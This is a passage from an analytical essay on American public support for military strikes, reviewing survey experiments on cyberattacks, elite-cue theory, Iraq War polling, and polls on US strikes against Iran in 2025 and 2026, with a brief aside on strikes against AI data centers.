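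Americans mostly hesitate to strike. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports a test in which 800 people recruited online chose a response to a fictional cyber crisis. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose offensive escalation. A poll had a similar result after the 2020 discovery that hackers, whom the United States linked to Russia, had spied on federal agencies through SolarWinds software. Among American women, half favored sanctions, 27 percent a cyberattack and 13 percent a physical response, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*.

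Espionage may simply seem too minor to bomb anyone over. Sarah Kreps and Debak Das of Cornell University tried to find out what would make a cyberattack serious enough. In *Assessing the Public's Threshold for War over Cyber Security* (2017), Kreps and Das had 2,000 Americans read that Russia had attacked the United States by computer. They randomly varied four details:

- The attack either drained money from several banks or caused meltdowns at several nuclear power plants.
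- The number of victims was either in the hundreds or in the thousands.
- Intelligence officials thought that Russia was either "probably" or "almost certainly" involved.
- The officials' assessment either had the support of both parties or did not.

The researchers then measured support for gathering more information, imposing economic sanctions, responding with a similar cyberattack and launching airstrikes. Support for airstrikes was about 32 points higher when people had died in a meltdown than when they had only lost money. Deaths made no difference to support for sanctions or for a similar cyberattack. Agreement between the parties added about 6 points to support for each of sanctions, a similar cyberattack and airstrikes. Support for airstrikes was almost 4 points higher with thousands of victims than with hundreds, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

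About a third of respondents supported airstrikes overall. If half of them read each scenario, the 32-point gap means support was roughly 17 percent after the bank theft and 49 percent after the meltdowns. About half of respondents were therefore unwilling to bomb Russia even after an attack that killed Americans and spread radiation, although Russia's nuclear arsenal probably made them more cautious than they would have been with a weaker enemy.

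The gap between the two scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems that people support strikes only after an attack has killed someone, because the two attacks differed in more than deaths. A government willing to melt down reactors is also more dangerous than one that robs banks. Kreps and Das acknowledged that the scenarios were qualitatively different and thought this was almost unavoidable in a test of the effect of deaths.

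In 2019, Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Naval War College published a better comparison, which held the damage constant and varied how the enemy caused it. Nearly 1,100 Americans read about an attack on critical infrastructure. Slides from Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, list nine versions, all involving a power plant. The enemy used a cyberattack, a conventional attack or a nuclear attack, and the result was economic loss, deaths or nuclear fallout. If people cared only about the damage, support for retaliation would be the same for all three kinds of attack.

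Kreps and Schneider reported in Good Authority that when an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, 55 percent in response to a conventional attack and 62 percent in response to a nuclear attack. If respondents were divided evenly, only about 120 people read each version of the scenario. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is then about twice its standard error, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 points. The 20-point gap between cyber and nuclear attacks is less likely to be due to chance.

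Kreps and Schneider asked whether a threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks would be credible, and concluded that the public's reluctance would undermine it. They offered several explanations for this reluctance. Americans had never seen a cyberattack kill thousands of people and may have been unable to imagine one. Deaths from a failed power grid come days later, without frightening pictures of bombs. It is also harder to be sure who carried out a cyberattack.

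About 53 percent of Americans favored a preventive strike on the nondemocracy in Tomz and Weeks's scenario, which had hurt nobody. That is close to the 55 percent who would retaliate for a conventional attack that killed thousands, and above the 42 percent who would retaliate for a deadly cyberattack. If people backed force only after an attack, support for the preventive strike should be much lower than support for retaliation. The comparison is crude because Tomz and Weeks told respondents that the strike would end the danger, while airstrikes after an attack can't undo the deaths. It still counts against the idea that most Americans rule out force until someone has attacked.

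A newer experiment by Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, supports only part of what Kreps and Schneider found. They showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel realistic television news reports of a terrorist attack on a railway. In each report, hackers or conventional terrorists either derailed a train, killing seven passengers, or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. A control group saw no report. Respondents then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6.

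Support was about 0.4 points lower after the theft by hackers than after the deadly conventional attack. But when hackers killed people, support was as high as when bombers did, so support depended on whether people died, whatever the method. The disagreement with Kreps and Schneider may come from the samples, because the effects came mainly from Britain and Israel. Among the Americans, support was about the same for every version, but only about 120 people saw each one, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

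Respondents who saw no report were as eager to retaliate as those who saw a report of a deadly conventional attack. In a follow-up with 737 people, those given no details pictured an attack with many deaths. People probably do the same when a pollster mentions a foreign "threat" without describing it, which would make the public look more willing to use force than it would be if people knew that nobody had been hurt.

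Other researchers doubt that deaths mark a sharp threshold. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) varied many features of a cyberattack at once and found that Americans favor retaliation in kind, and that support for harsher responses rose gradually with the severity of the attack. "There is no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack", they write, as quoted in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022).

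### Doubt or principle

People who expect the public to back force can reasonably reply that citizens may hold back because they aren't convinced of the danger, rather than because they think it wrong to strike a country that has done no violence. They may doubt who carried out a cyberattack or what a weapons program is for. If so, q is low, m is close to zero, and better evidence would remove the reluctance.

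The best support for the reply comes from Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), *Responding to Uncertainty*. Their survey experiment varied whether an attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how certain the government was about the culprit, and how long it took to identify them. Secrecy reduced support for retaliation more than any other factor, for physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. Respondents strongly supported retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. Much of the reluctance to retaliate for cyberattacks may therefore come from uncertainty about the culprit, which would also explain why Kreps and Schneider found a gap when the damage was identical.

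This conflicts with Kreps and Das, whose respondents reacted the same way whether Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" to blame. Kreps and Das suspected that the two phrases were too similar to create much doubt, and that the information about party agreement may have masked the effect. Ryan Shandler, who led the three-country study, now studies how uncertainty affects opinion about cyberattacks. He says in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that voters won't support retaliation for every attack.

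His earlier study gives some support to the opposite side. Shandler and his colleagues found that the attacks raised support for retaliation by making people angry, and that neither anxiety nor a sense of threat explained the effect. Anger is a reaction to a past wrong, while a sense of threat concerns what may happen next. So if anger is what makes people want to hit back, a program that has wronged nobody will not produce that desire, however dangerous it is. But the researchers did not randomize anger, just as Tomz and Weeks did not randomize perceived threat in their experiment, so anger may not be the cause. Hedgecock and Sukin also cite a 2021 study by Snider and colleagues in which perceived threat did matter.

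None of these cyberattack experiments can settle whether publics resist striking a weapons program, because in all of them the enemy has already done harm. Hedgecock and Sukin separated doubt from damage, but the doubt was about who had carried out an attack. When an enrichment plant's location is known, its owner is known too, and the doubt is about what the owner will do with it. A government can't resolve that doubt the way it might trace a cyberattack.

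The closest evidence on principled objections comes from Carpenter and Montgomery's reminders about the rule against targeting civilians and from Tomz and Weeks's finding that people thought it more immoral to attack a democracy. Both results suggest that m is above zero, but they concern whom a country may attack. Neither shows how much support a strike loses because the target has not attacked first.

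To measure whether people object on principle to striking a country that has not attacked, researchers could describe a country with a fixed chance of using its weapon, say one in five, and vary only whether it has attacked a neighbor before. They would also have to ask respondents what chance they believed, since many people would assume that a past attacker was more dangerous even when told the chance was the same. If support still differed among people who gave the same estimate, principle would be the more likely reason.

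A government that wants to threaten a strike would plan differently depending on why voters are reluctant. If they doubt the danger, the government can publish intelligence or invite inspectors to confirm it. If they object to striking first, evidence about centrifuges will help less, and the target can sustain that objection by avoiding provocation while it finishes its weapons program.

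## The view that publics follow their leaders, so advance polls say little

In the two accounts above, people already have an opinion about bombing a weapons plant before a pollster asks. Some political scientists doubt that most people do, since nothing in their lives requires one. They argue that voters form an opinion when military action begins and take it largely from a politician, general or expert they trust. A signal from such a person is called an *elite cue*.

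Before the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the level of public support that polls found depended heavily on how the question was worded. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) cites a comparison by the political scientist John Mueller, in which 28 percent of Americans appeared willing to "initiate war", 38 percent to "go to war", 46 percent to "engage in combat" and 65 percent to "use military force". The phrases differ in tone and a little in meaning, but people with firm opinions would hardly swing by 37 points between them.

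### How a cue becomes an opinion

The standard account of how publics follow their leaders is the Receive-Accept-Sample model in Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People first have to hear and understand a message, which attentive people do more often. They then accept it unless it clashes with their political leanings and they know enough to notice. Someone who doesn't know a senator's party, for example, can't reject the senator's argument on partisan grounds. When a pollster asks for their opinion, people have no stored answer to report, so they average whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

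Suppose a voter has picked up four reasons for bombing a plant and six against. If she answers a poll based on whichever reason comes to mind, she will support the strike about 40 percent of the time. The president then gives a week of speeches, and she accepts six more reasons in favor. Now 10 of her 16 reasons are for the strike, and she will support it about 62 percent of the time, although she still holds all six of her old objections.

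The speeches persuade fewer voters in the other party, and fewest among those who follow the news least or most closely. For example, if opposition voters who ignore the news have a 10 percent chance of hearing the president's case and an 80 percent chance of accepting it once they hear it, he persuades 8 percent of them. If moderately attentive opponents have a 50 percent chance of hearing it and a 40 percent chance of accepting it, he persuades 20 percent. If close followers of politics have a 90 percent chance of hearing it but only a 10 percent chance of accepting it, because they recognize it as the other side's case, he persuades 9 percent.

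Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, applied this reasoning to war in *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007). Using surveys from World War II and the Iraq War, he found little sign that citizens weigh costs against benefits, as they do in the first view's formula. Support depended instead on whether politicians agreed. The public gave them great latitude when they were united, but voters split when politicians did. He argued that a single prominent leader can be enough to divide the public, because people who distrust a president treat his support for a war as a reason to oppose it, even if their own party's leaders keep quiet.

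MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War* quotes Berinsky as saying that support for war mostly followed partisan conflict, though Pearl Harbor and September 11 also affected it. A weapons program that has harmed no one involves no comparable attack that could move opinion by itself, so cues from leaders should matter more.

### Where cues work and where they fail

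In June 2006 Berinsky asked Americans about a hypothetical military intervention in South Korea. Party endorsements changed their answers, and information about casualties made no significant difference. But the war in Iraq was going badly at the time, and Democrats and Republicans gave very different answers whichever version of the question they read. An experiment on another issue might have had different results.

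Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, tested whether expert opinion sways the public, using nine foreign policy questions in a 2012 survey of 2,000 Americans. For each question, some respondents read only a few background facts. Others also read the opinion of people randomly labeled as experts, Democratic experts or Republican experts. The opinion on each question was the same under all three labels. On Iran, the experts said the United States should not bomb the nuclear program.

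For four of the issues, the table gives the percentage of Republicans who disagreed with the experts when they read no expert opinion, and then the change, in percentage points, for each messenger. Only the drops of 10 points or more were statistically significant, and the drop on Syria was significant only by a looser standard than usual.

| Issue | Experts' position | Disagreed at the start | Experts, no party named | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
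|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's currency | Don't retaliate | 68 | −21 | −24 | −25 |
| Carbon trading | Adopt it | 62 | +4 | +1 | −11 |
| Syria | Intervene | 59 | −5 | +2 | −10 |
| Iran's nuclear program | Don't bomb it | 58 | −7 | −2 | −14 |

On China's currency, experts from either party could persuade Republicans. Most people in both parties had started out disagreeing with the experts, and the issue was not tied to party loyalty. Iran was. Without any expert opinion, 58 percent of Republicans and 17 percent of Democrats favored the airstrike. Only Republican experts changed Republicans' views, and no experts changed the views of Democrats, most of whom already opposed bombing.

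The 14-point effect on Iran is large, but if the groups were equal in size, only about 185 Republicans read each version, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 24 points. More than half of those who dropped their support moved to "don't know" rather than to opposition. Republicans were under two fifths of the sample, so if nobody else changed their view, the shift would lower support in the whole public by only about five points. All the experts argued against the strike, so the experiment doesn't show whether an appeal to bomb Iran would have worked equally well.

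Cues changed opinion least on Syria. About six in ten people in each party opposed intervening in its civil war, so many people could have been persuaded and partisanship was unlikely to get in the way, yet the messages had small effects. Guisinger and Saunders repeated the question from August 30 to September 4, 2013, when the Syrian government had allegedly used chemical weapons and American airstrikes seemed close, and none of the messages had an appreciable effect. They suspect that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had left people in both parties too weary to support another. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the view, because it shows that the public can have a settled opinion about using force in a country most people know little about.

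Alley (2023) reports that party leaders have extensive influence over opinion on military alliances, but that some people's views are rigid. In experiments described in Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues*, respondents moved toward the position they heard other respondents held, while the effect of party leaders varied greatly with the issue and the voter. If people take cues from one another, a widely reported poll showing little support for a strike may itself reduce support further.

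### The rally effect

A *rally effect* is a brief rise in support for a leader after military action or a crisis begins. Patriotism accounts for part of it. Zaller's model suggests that it also happens because the president dominates the news in the first days and the opposition often withholds criticism, so most of the messages people receive favor the action.

Rallies are usually small, with most limited uses of force moving a president's approval by a few points at most. The famous surges followed attacks on the country or major wars. George W. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51 percent just before September 11, 2001 to 90 percent two weeks later. Rallies also fade. Saunders (2024), in *The Insiders' Game*, reports that Barack Obama's gain in approval after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011 lasted only a few weeks. Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver (2007), in *Iraq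 the Vote*, note that both President Bushes had tremendous support after launching wars in Iraq but were soon deadlocked in the polls with their Democratic challengers. Even a brief rally can have lasting results. Maxey argues that early deference to presidents over the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq allowed institutional changes that were hard to reverse.

Party division has since made large rallies less likely. If 40 percent of voters belong to the president's party and 90 percent of them already approve of him, winning over the rest of the party would raise his national approval by only four points. A larger gain has to come from independents and the other party's voters, and opposition politicians now criticize a strike within hours, as they did over Iran in 2025 and 2026. Weariness after two long wars probably weakens rallies too, though the two causes are hard to separate because they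 grew over the same years.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

The Iraq War looks like the best case for this view, although the polls make that case less simple. The Bush administration spent more than a year persuading the country to attack a suspected weapons program, the public went along, and the weapons turned out not to exist.

Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public* (2023) reports that in January 2002, before Bush made his case in that month's State of the Union address, 73 percent of Americans favored military action to remove Saddam Hussein. More than half favored it even if thousands of American troops might be killed or wounded. September 11 was four months past, and Americans already considered Iraq dangerous, as the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War* points out.

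Over the next year officials warned of a mushroom cloud and of Iraqi contacts with al-Qaeda. By October 2002, 65 percent of Americans thought that Hussein was close to having nuclear weapons, and another 14 percent volunteered that he already had them. Two thirds believed he had helped the September 11 attackers, a link senior officials hinted at but never directly claimed. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the evidence to the United Nations, and 61 percent said he had explained clearly why force might be necessary. Yet in the months before the invasion, support for the war ranged between 55 and 68 percent, lower than before the officials' campaign began. At most, the campaign kept support from falling further as war approached.

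Cues from party leaders help explain who supported the Iraq war. In mid-February 2003, 83 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats were in favor. In Congress, almost all Republicans had voted for the war resolution the previous October, while 61 percent of House Democrats and 42 percent of Senate Democrats had voted against it. Zaller found that well-informed Democrats among the public resisted Bush's policy, as his model implies, since they would have known that many in their party opposed it. Some well-informed Republicans resisted too, which is harder to explain because their leaders almost all supported the war. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino explain the Democrats' views differently. They argue, in work discussed by Good Authority, that Democratic politicians voiced little public opposition and that many rank-and-file Democrats followed foreign critics of the war instead.

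Before the Iraq war, a poll question with conditions attached predicted later support much less well than a plainer one. In September 2002 Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans would favor an invasion if the United Nations supported it, 37 percent if the United Nations opposed it, and 38 percent if the United States had to go alone. The Security Council never voted to authorize the war, though Britain and others joined it, so events fell between Gallup's best and worst cases. Support still reached 74 percent in May 2003, far higher than a literal reading of the conditions would have suggested. Pew's plainer question came much closer. It found about two thirds in favor in February 2003, and the rally added roughly eight points.

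Many Democrats in Congress seem to have distrusted the conditional polls. A party strategist told the *Washington Post* at the time that every House Democrat in a tough race planned to vote for the resolution. Zaller thinks they expected voters to punish weakness toward Hussein once Republicans attacked them for it, whatever those voters were telling pollsters. He calls this kind of disposition *latent opinion*, which polls may miss and a crisis brings out. In 1988 only 18 percent of Americans would have sent troops to defend Saudi Arabia against Iran, but two years later, after Iraq had invaded neighboring Kuwait, about 75 percent favored sending them. The invasion itself caused much of that change, so it is better evidence that advance polls can mislead than that leaders move public opinion.

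Latent opinion also makes it harder to tell whether leaders are influencing voters or the reverse. If politicians choose positions by guessing what voters will want, then voters who seem to follow their leaders are partly adopting positions chosen to match their own expected views. Zaller, who developed the argument that leaders shape public opinion, now says that his book overstated their influence for this reason.

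After the invasion the inspectors found no weapons, and an insurgency grew. The share of Americans who said the war was going well fell from over 90 percent in its early weeks to about 60 percent by late summer 2003. That October, 56 percent of Democrats wanted the troops home as soon as possible, 12 points more than a month before. Most Republicans still backed the war after its main justification had failed. By 2018, 48 percent of Americans thought the decision to use force was wrong and 43 percent thought it was right (Pew Research Center, 2018). Five years later, only 36 percent thought the invasion was right (Air Force Times, *Polls show support for Iraq War drop in 20 years post invasion*, 2023).

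It's impossible to say how much of the decline in support for the Iraq war came from the failure to find weapons, since American deaths were mounting and Democratic politicians were turning against the war at the same time. But a president who could make public opinion would not have lost it this way. A leader who raided a single plant might avoid an insurgency, but he could still lose support if the plant turned out to have been making reactor fuel.

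### Bargains among insiders

Saunders, who also co-wrote the study of cues, thinks both sides of this argument focus too much on the public. She argues that presidents seldom change the public's mind and often start or prolong wars that the public doesn't want. Instead, they have to satisfy legislators, military leaders and senior officials. Voters can remove a president every four years at most, but these insiders deal with him daily and can block his legislation, sabotage a policy or tell reporters that his plan will fail.

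A president can bargain with other political and military leaders in ways he can't bargain with millions of voters. He may give a senator a concession on another issue, change the strategy to suit the generals, or keep skeptics out of meetings and exaggerate the odds of success. The agreement voters then see is partly a result of these efforts. This matters for Zaller's model and Berinsky's, because a citizen who takes a united leadership as a sign that a war is wise may be relying on support the president won through concessions.

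Saunders argues that the bargaining favors hawks. A president with a dovish reputation who refuses to fight has to use political capital to defend himself, though he usually wants it for domestic programs. A hawkish president can often win over doves with a small concession, for instance on procedure. Insiders can also stop a war, particularly when the president is reluctant or success looks doubtful. In August 2013 the British Parliament voted down Prime Minister David Cameron's plan to strike Syria. Obama, already ambivalent, handed the decision to Congress, where most members did not want to go on record.

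That example doesn't separate the influence of insiders from that of voters, since more than 80 percent of Americans surveyed that week either opposed intervening in Syria or had no opinion. Saunders's wider evidence is case studies of American presidents from the early Cold War to the wars after September 11. Such studies can show that a president made a concession to a general, but they can't easily rule out that the general's leverage came from the threat of going public. Saunders accepts that some of it does. If so, voters matter even when nobody consults them, and experiments on officials are a better test of how much voters matter.

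### Divided leaders and unfamiliar targets

Even if every voter followed a leader, a president could not count on a majority, because voters follow different leaders. Suppose that 30 percent of voters belong to the president's party, 30 percent to the opposition and 40 percent to neither. If he orders a strike and 85 percent of his own party, 15 percent of the opposition and 40 percent of the rest support it, total support is 46 percent. If opposition leaders endorse the strike, and support among their voters and the unaffiliated rises to 60 percent, the total is about 68 percent. The majority in this example depends on the opposition leaders' endorsement, which the president controls only as far as he can bargain for it.

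This also limits the claim that advance polls are worthless. Where the parties took sides long ago, as they had on bombing Iran by 2012, voters have already heard their party's position, and an early poll broken down by party should predict later opinion fairly well. Early polls should be least reliable on issues where no party has taken a side.

A data center that trains AI is such a subject. The nearest comparison in the 2012 experiments is the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, on which 74 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans had no opinion. Reading what unnamed experts thought raised agreement with them by 16 points among Democrats and 23 among Republicans. If opinion on data centers works the same way, the first scientists and generals to speak could sway people in both parties. Their influence would shrink once a president took up the cause, because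 people who distrust him would begin to associate it with him.

The comparison may overstate the experts' influence, though. Trade disputes are obscure in every respect, while a strike on a data center has an unfamiliar target but is an act everyone understands. People who have never heard of a training run may still have firm views about bombing China. The experts who failed to shift opinion on Syria faced firm views of this kind, and a president asking for a strike on a data center could too.

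## Polls on the strikes against Iran in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence so far concerns invented countries and hypothetical choices. Iran provides a real test, because the United States has bombed its nuclear program twice, and pollsters questioned Americans before the bombing, within hours of it, and months later.

### A short raid and a long war

In June 2025 Israel launched a surprise attack on Iran. American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear facilities on June 21, and President Trump said they had been "completely and fully obliterated". Two days later Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, reportedly without killing anyone, and Trump announced a ceasefire. Telhami (2025), in *Only 30% of Americans Say U.S. Attack on Iran Made It Less*, notes that the ceasefire eased critics' fears of a long war.

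The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, on a much larger scale. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit military sites as well as nuclear facilities. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026) reports that another round of mediation ended in early November without a breakthrough.

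In early December the U.S. Navy was blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships through the strait, where tankers were still hitting mines. According to Arutz Sheva's *יו"ר הפרלמנט האיראני*, Trump had told a Fox News reporter a few days earlier that he was leaning toward another broad campaign in 2027 unless Iran agreed to a deal.

Both attacks were preventive. Iran was not about to attack the United States in June 2025, and ABC News reported in March 2026 that Trump's own officials had told congressional staff much the same about the second attack. But neither attack exactly matches a strike on a non-violent weapons program. Iran was already exchanging fire with Israel when the American bombers arrived in 2025, and in 2026 the attackers targeted the government as well as the nuclear program. The June 2025 raid is the closer match.

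### Before the bombs fell

Pollsters had asked Americans about bombing Iran for nearly 20 years, and the answers depended mostly on the alternative offered. When Gallup asked in 2007 how to get Iran to shut down its nuclear program, fewer than one in five people chose military action, and about three quarters preferred economic and diplomatic efforts. In 2012 the Pew Research Center asked whether it was more important to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, even if that took military action, or to avoid a war, even if Iran got the bomb. Prevention was the choice of 58 percent, and 30 percent chose avoiding war. A Reuters/Ipsos poll a month later found that 56 percent would support military action if there was evidence that Iran was building a nuclear weapon.

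The 2012 questions left out the hardest parts of the decision. Pew's wording treated force as something that would work, so respondents could set s in the earlier formula close to one. The Reuters/Ipsos wording assumed proof that Iran was building a bomb, which let respondents set q high. Majorities accepted force under these assumptions, as did about half of Americans in the experiment by Tomz and Weeks, which made similar ones.

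By the eve of the Israeli attack in June 2025, however, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats opposed American military action to end Iran's nuclear program, according to Telhami, who directs the University of Maryland's Critical Issues Poll. Polls taken before the strikes therefore gave opposite results, depending on whether the question assumed that the danger was real and that force would end it.

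### After the bombs fell

Pollsters described the attacks in different words. In June 2025, Ipsos' *Most Americans support immediately ending U.S. involvement in the conflict with Iran* (2025) referred to airstrikes on "Iranian military targets", although all three targets were nuclear facilities. CNN asked respondents to judge the decision to take military action, according to *A majority of Americans disapproves of Trump’s Iran airstrikes, CNN poll finds* by Edwards-Levy, Agiesta and Wu.

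Ipsos' *More Americans disapprove than approve of U.S. strikes against Iran* (2026) reports poll results from the opening weekend of the 2026 war. *Most Americans do not support latest Iran strikes, 3 polls find* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) compares them with results from CNN and *Washington Post* polls, which asked about Trump ordering the airstrikes. Later figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026), *Most Americans oppose military action in Iran* (Guskin, 2026), Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) and RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026).

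In the table, quotation marks show a pollster's exact words, and the other entries paraphrase the question. Some of the "unsure" figures, and CNN's 41 percent approval in 2026, were calculated by subtracting the other two answers from 100 percent. The last column shows approval as a share of the people who gave a view.

| Pollster | Dates | What respondents judged | Approve | Disapprove | Unsure or no answer | Approval among those with a view |
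|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | June 21–23, 2025 | US airstrikes on Iranian military targets | 36 | 45 | 18 | 44 |
| CNN | June 22–23, 2025 | The decision to take military action | 44 | 56 | Not offered | 44 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Feb. 28–Mar. 1, 2026 | US military strikes against Iran | 27 | 43 | 30 | 39 |
| CNN | Feb. 28–Mar. 1, 2026 | The decision to take military action | 41 | 59 | Not offered | 41 |
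| *Washington Post* | Mar. 1, 2026 | Trump ordering airstrikes | 39 | 52 | 9 | 43 |
| Pew | Mar. 16–22, 2026 | Whether using military force was the right decision | 38 | 59 | 3 | 39 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Mar. 20–23, 2026 | US military strikes in Iran | 35 | 61 | 4 | 36 |
| Gallup | June 1–15, 2026 | "this U.S. military action against Iran" | 34 | 63 | 4 | 35 |
| Reagan Institute | Nov. 4–12, 2026 | "the U.S. military actions taken against Iran this year" | 45 | 50 | 5 | 47 |
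| Reuters/Ipsos | Nov. 6–9, 2026 | "the way President Donald Trump is handling" Iran | 26 | 62 | 12 | 30 |
| Economist/YouGov | Nov. 20–23, 2026 | Whether the decision "to go to war in Iran" was right | 25 | 57 | 18 | 30 |

The table omits a further poll, by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, because its overall percentages would combine opinions of a possible strike with opinions of a completed one. Ipsos' *Poll on Americans views towards U.S. Airstrikes against Iran* (2025) explains that interviewers questioned 1,144 adults from June 20 to 23, 2025, and that the bombing happened partway through. Researchers could compare the early and late answers, but people who answer a survey on its first day tend to differ from those who need reminders.

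### Why the numbers differ

Much of the difference between polls comes from whether respondents could say they were unsure. In the first days of the 2026 war, approval was 27 percent in one poll and 41 percent in another. Among respondents who gave a view, approval in the three polls from those days was 39, 41 and 43 percent, and sampling error alone could produce gaps that small. The eight-point gap between Reuters/Ipsos and CNN in June 2025 disappears when only respondents who gave a view are counted.

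Most people who were unsure in the first days seem to have adopted their party's position. Between the opening weekend and late March, the unsure share in the Reuters/Ipsos polls fell from 30 percent to about 4. Approval among Republicans rose from 55 to 75 percent, while disapproval rose from 74 to 93 percent among Democrats and from 44 to 69 percent among independents. Nationally, disapproval rose 18 points and approval rose 8. A change in the answer options could explain part of the drop in the unsure share, but not why Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions.

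The much higher approval in surveys by the Ronald Reagan Institute, which polls Americans on defense and foreign policy twice a year, is harder to explain. RealClearPolitics points out that the institute's question uses "military actions" rather than "war" and doesn't mention Trump. Both choices could raise approval and may explain part of the gap in November, when approval was only about 25 percent in the polls that named Trump or used the word "war."

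But Gallup's June question also referred to military action and didn't name Trump, and only 34 percent approved. The Reagan Institute's figure for about the same weeks was 54 percent. The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) reports interviews with 1,254 adults from May 26 to June 3. Chance cannot plausibly explain a 20-point gap between samples of that size. Naming Trump didn't obviously lower approval in the *Washington Post* poll either, since approval there was as high as in the CNN poll that weekend. The institute may reach a different mix of people, or its earlier questions about military strength and foreign enemies may make respondents more hawkish. Either way, the change between two Reagan surveys is more informative than the level in any one of them. Approval fell from 54 to 45 percent between June and November, and strong approval from 31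 to 21 percent.

### Party, age and the kind of Republican

Gallup's June poll found that 79 percent of Republicans, 26 percent of independents and 8 percent of Democrats approved of the military action. The next largest difference was by age, with approval at 15 percent among adults under 35 and 47 percent among those 55 and over. Approval was also 12 points higher among men than among women.

Republicans were less united than those figures suggest. In Pew's March survey, 85 percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning adults aged 50 and over thought the decision to use force was right, compared with 58 percent of younger ones. Shafaq News' *Iran war loses ground with Americans as Israel support slips* (2026) reports a wider split in the November Reagan survey, where 86 percent of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved, compared with 51 percent of the rest. Loyalty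 to Trump therefore predicted support better than being a Republican did.

CNN asked much the same question in both years, so the results are roughly comparable. Approval was 44 percent after the June 2025 raid on three sites and 41 percent after the opening of the 2026 war, which had already killed a head of state. With about a thousand people in each poll, that difference could easily be chance. Approval in the first two days was similar for a small attack and a very large one, which suggests that many Americans were reacting to the president who ordered them.

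In the autumn of 2025, a Reagan Institute survey found that 60 percent of Americans and 39 percent of Democrats supported the June strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. *New Survey Reveals 60 Percent of Americans Approved of U.S. Strikes* (2025) reports these results and was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. A year later, the institute found that 45 percent of Americans and 25 percent of Democrats approved of the 2026 military actions. The two surveys share a sponsor and similar methods, so whatever raises the institute's numbers should affect both, though only the 2025 question concerned nuclear facilities. Even so, public acceptance grew after the 2025 raid, which ended in days without American deaths, and fell as the 2026 war dragged on.

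### Casualties and fuel

On the first weekend of the 2026 war, Ipsos asked Americans what would change their support for further action. Fifty-four percent said American casualties would make them less likely to support it, and nearly half said they would be more likely to support it if it ended Iran's nuclear program or brought a friendly government to power. These answers show what people think ought to matter to them, but they are not forecasts. Answers to conditional questions before the Iraq War were a poor guide to what people later thought.

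Fuel prices became the war's most visible cost at home. Brent crude, the benchmark for world oil prices, rose from about $71 a barrel on the eve of the war to a peak of $138 on April 7, and was still at $99 at the end of November. In October, gasoline cost 37 percent more than a year earlier. In a late March AP-NORC poll, 45 percent of Americans were very or extremely worried about affording gasoline in the coming months, up from 30 percent in December. In the same poll, 67 percent rated stopping fuel prices from rising as highly important, and 65 percent said the same about stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

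In a later YouGov poll for the Institute for Global Affairs, 56 percent wanted the government to put avoiding price increases ahead of Trump's war goals, and 22 percent wanted the reverse, according to UA.News' *44% of Americans less likely to support candidates backing war with Iran* (2026). People can consider an Iranian bomb a grave danger and still not accept higher gas prices to prevent it, particularly if they doubt that the war will prevent it.

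Fuel prices can't be why the war was unpopular at the start. The *Washington Post* found 52 percent opposed on March 1, one day after the bombing began and before most drivers could have paid more for fuel. Prices may have stopped approval from recovering and probably contributed to its later decline, but by then the fighting had also lasted far longer than the few weeks Trump had predicted.

### What happens when people hear that the target is nuclear

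A Tyson Group poll offers the most direct evidence of how people react to a strike aimed only at a weapons program. The firm surveyed 1,027 voters online on June 25 and 26, 2025, just after the ceasefire. Respondents said whether they approved of bombing Iran, then answered again after reading that the strikes had targeted only Iran's uranium enrichment. Axios' *Most voters back Iran strikes, but worry about attacks on U.S* reports that support then rose among Republicans, Democrats and independents, and that a majority of voters favored limited strikes. Pollster Ryan Tyson concluded that support increases when voters understand the strategic reason for the strikes.

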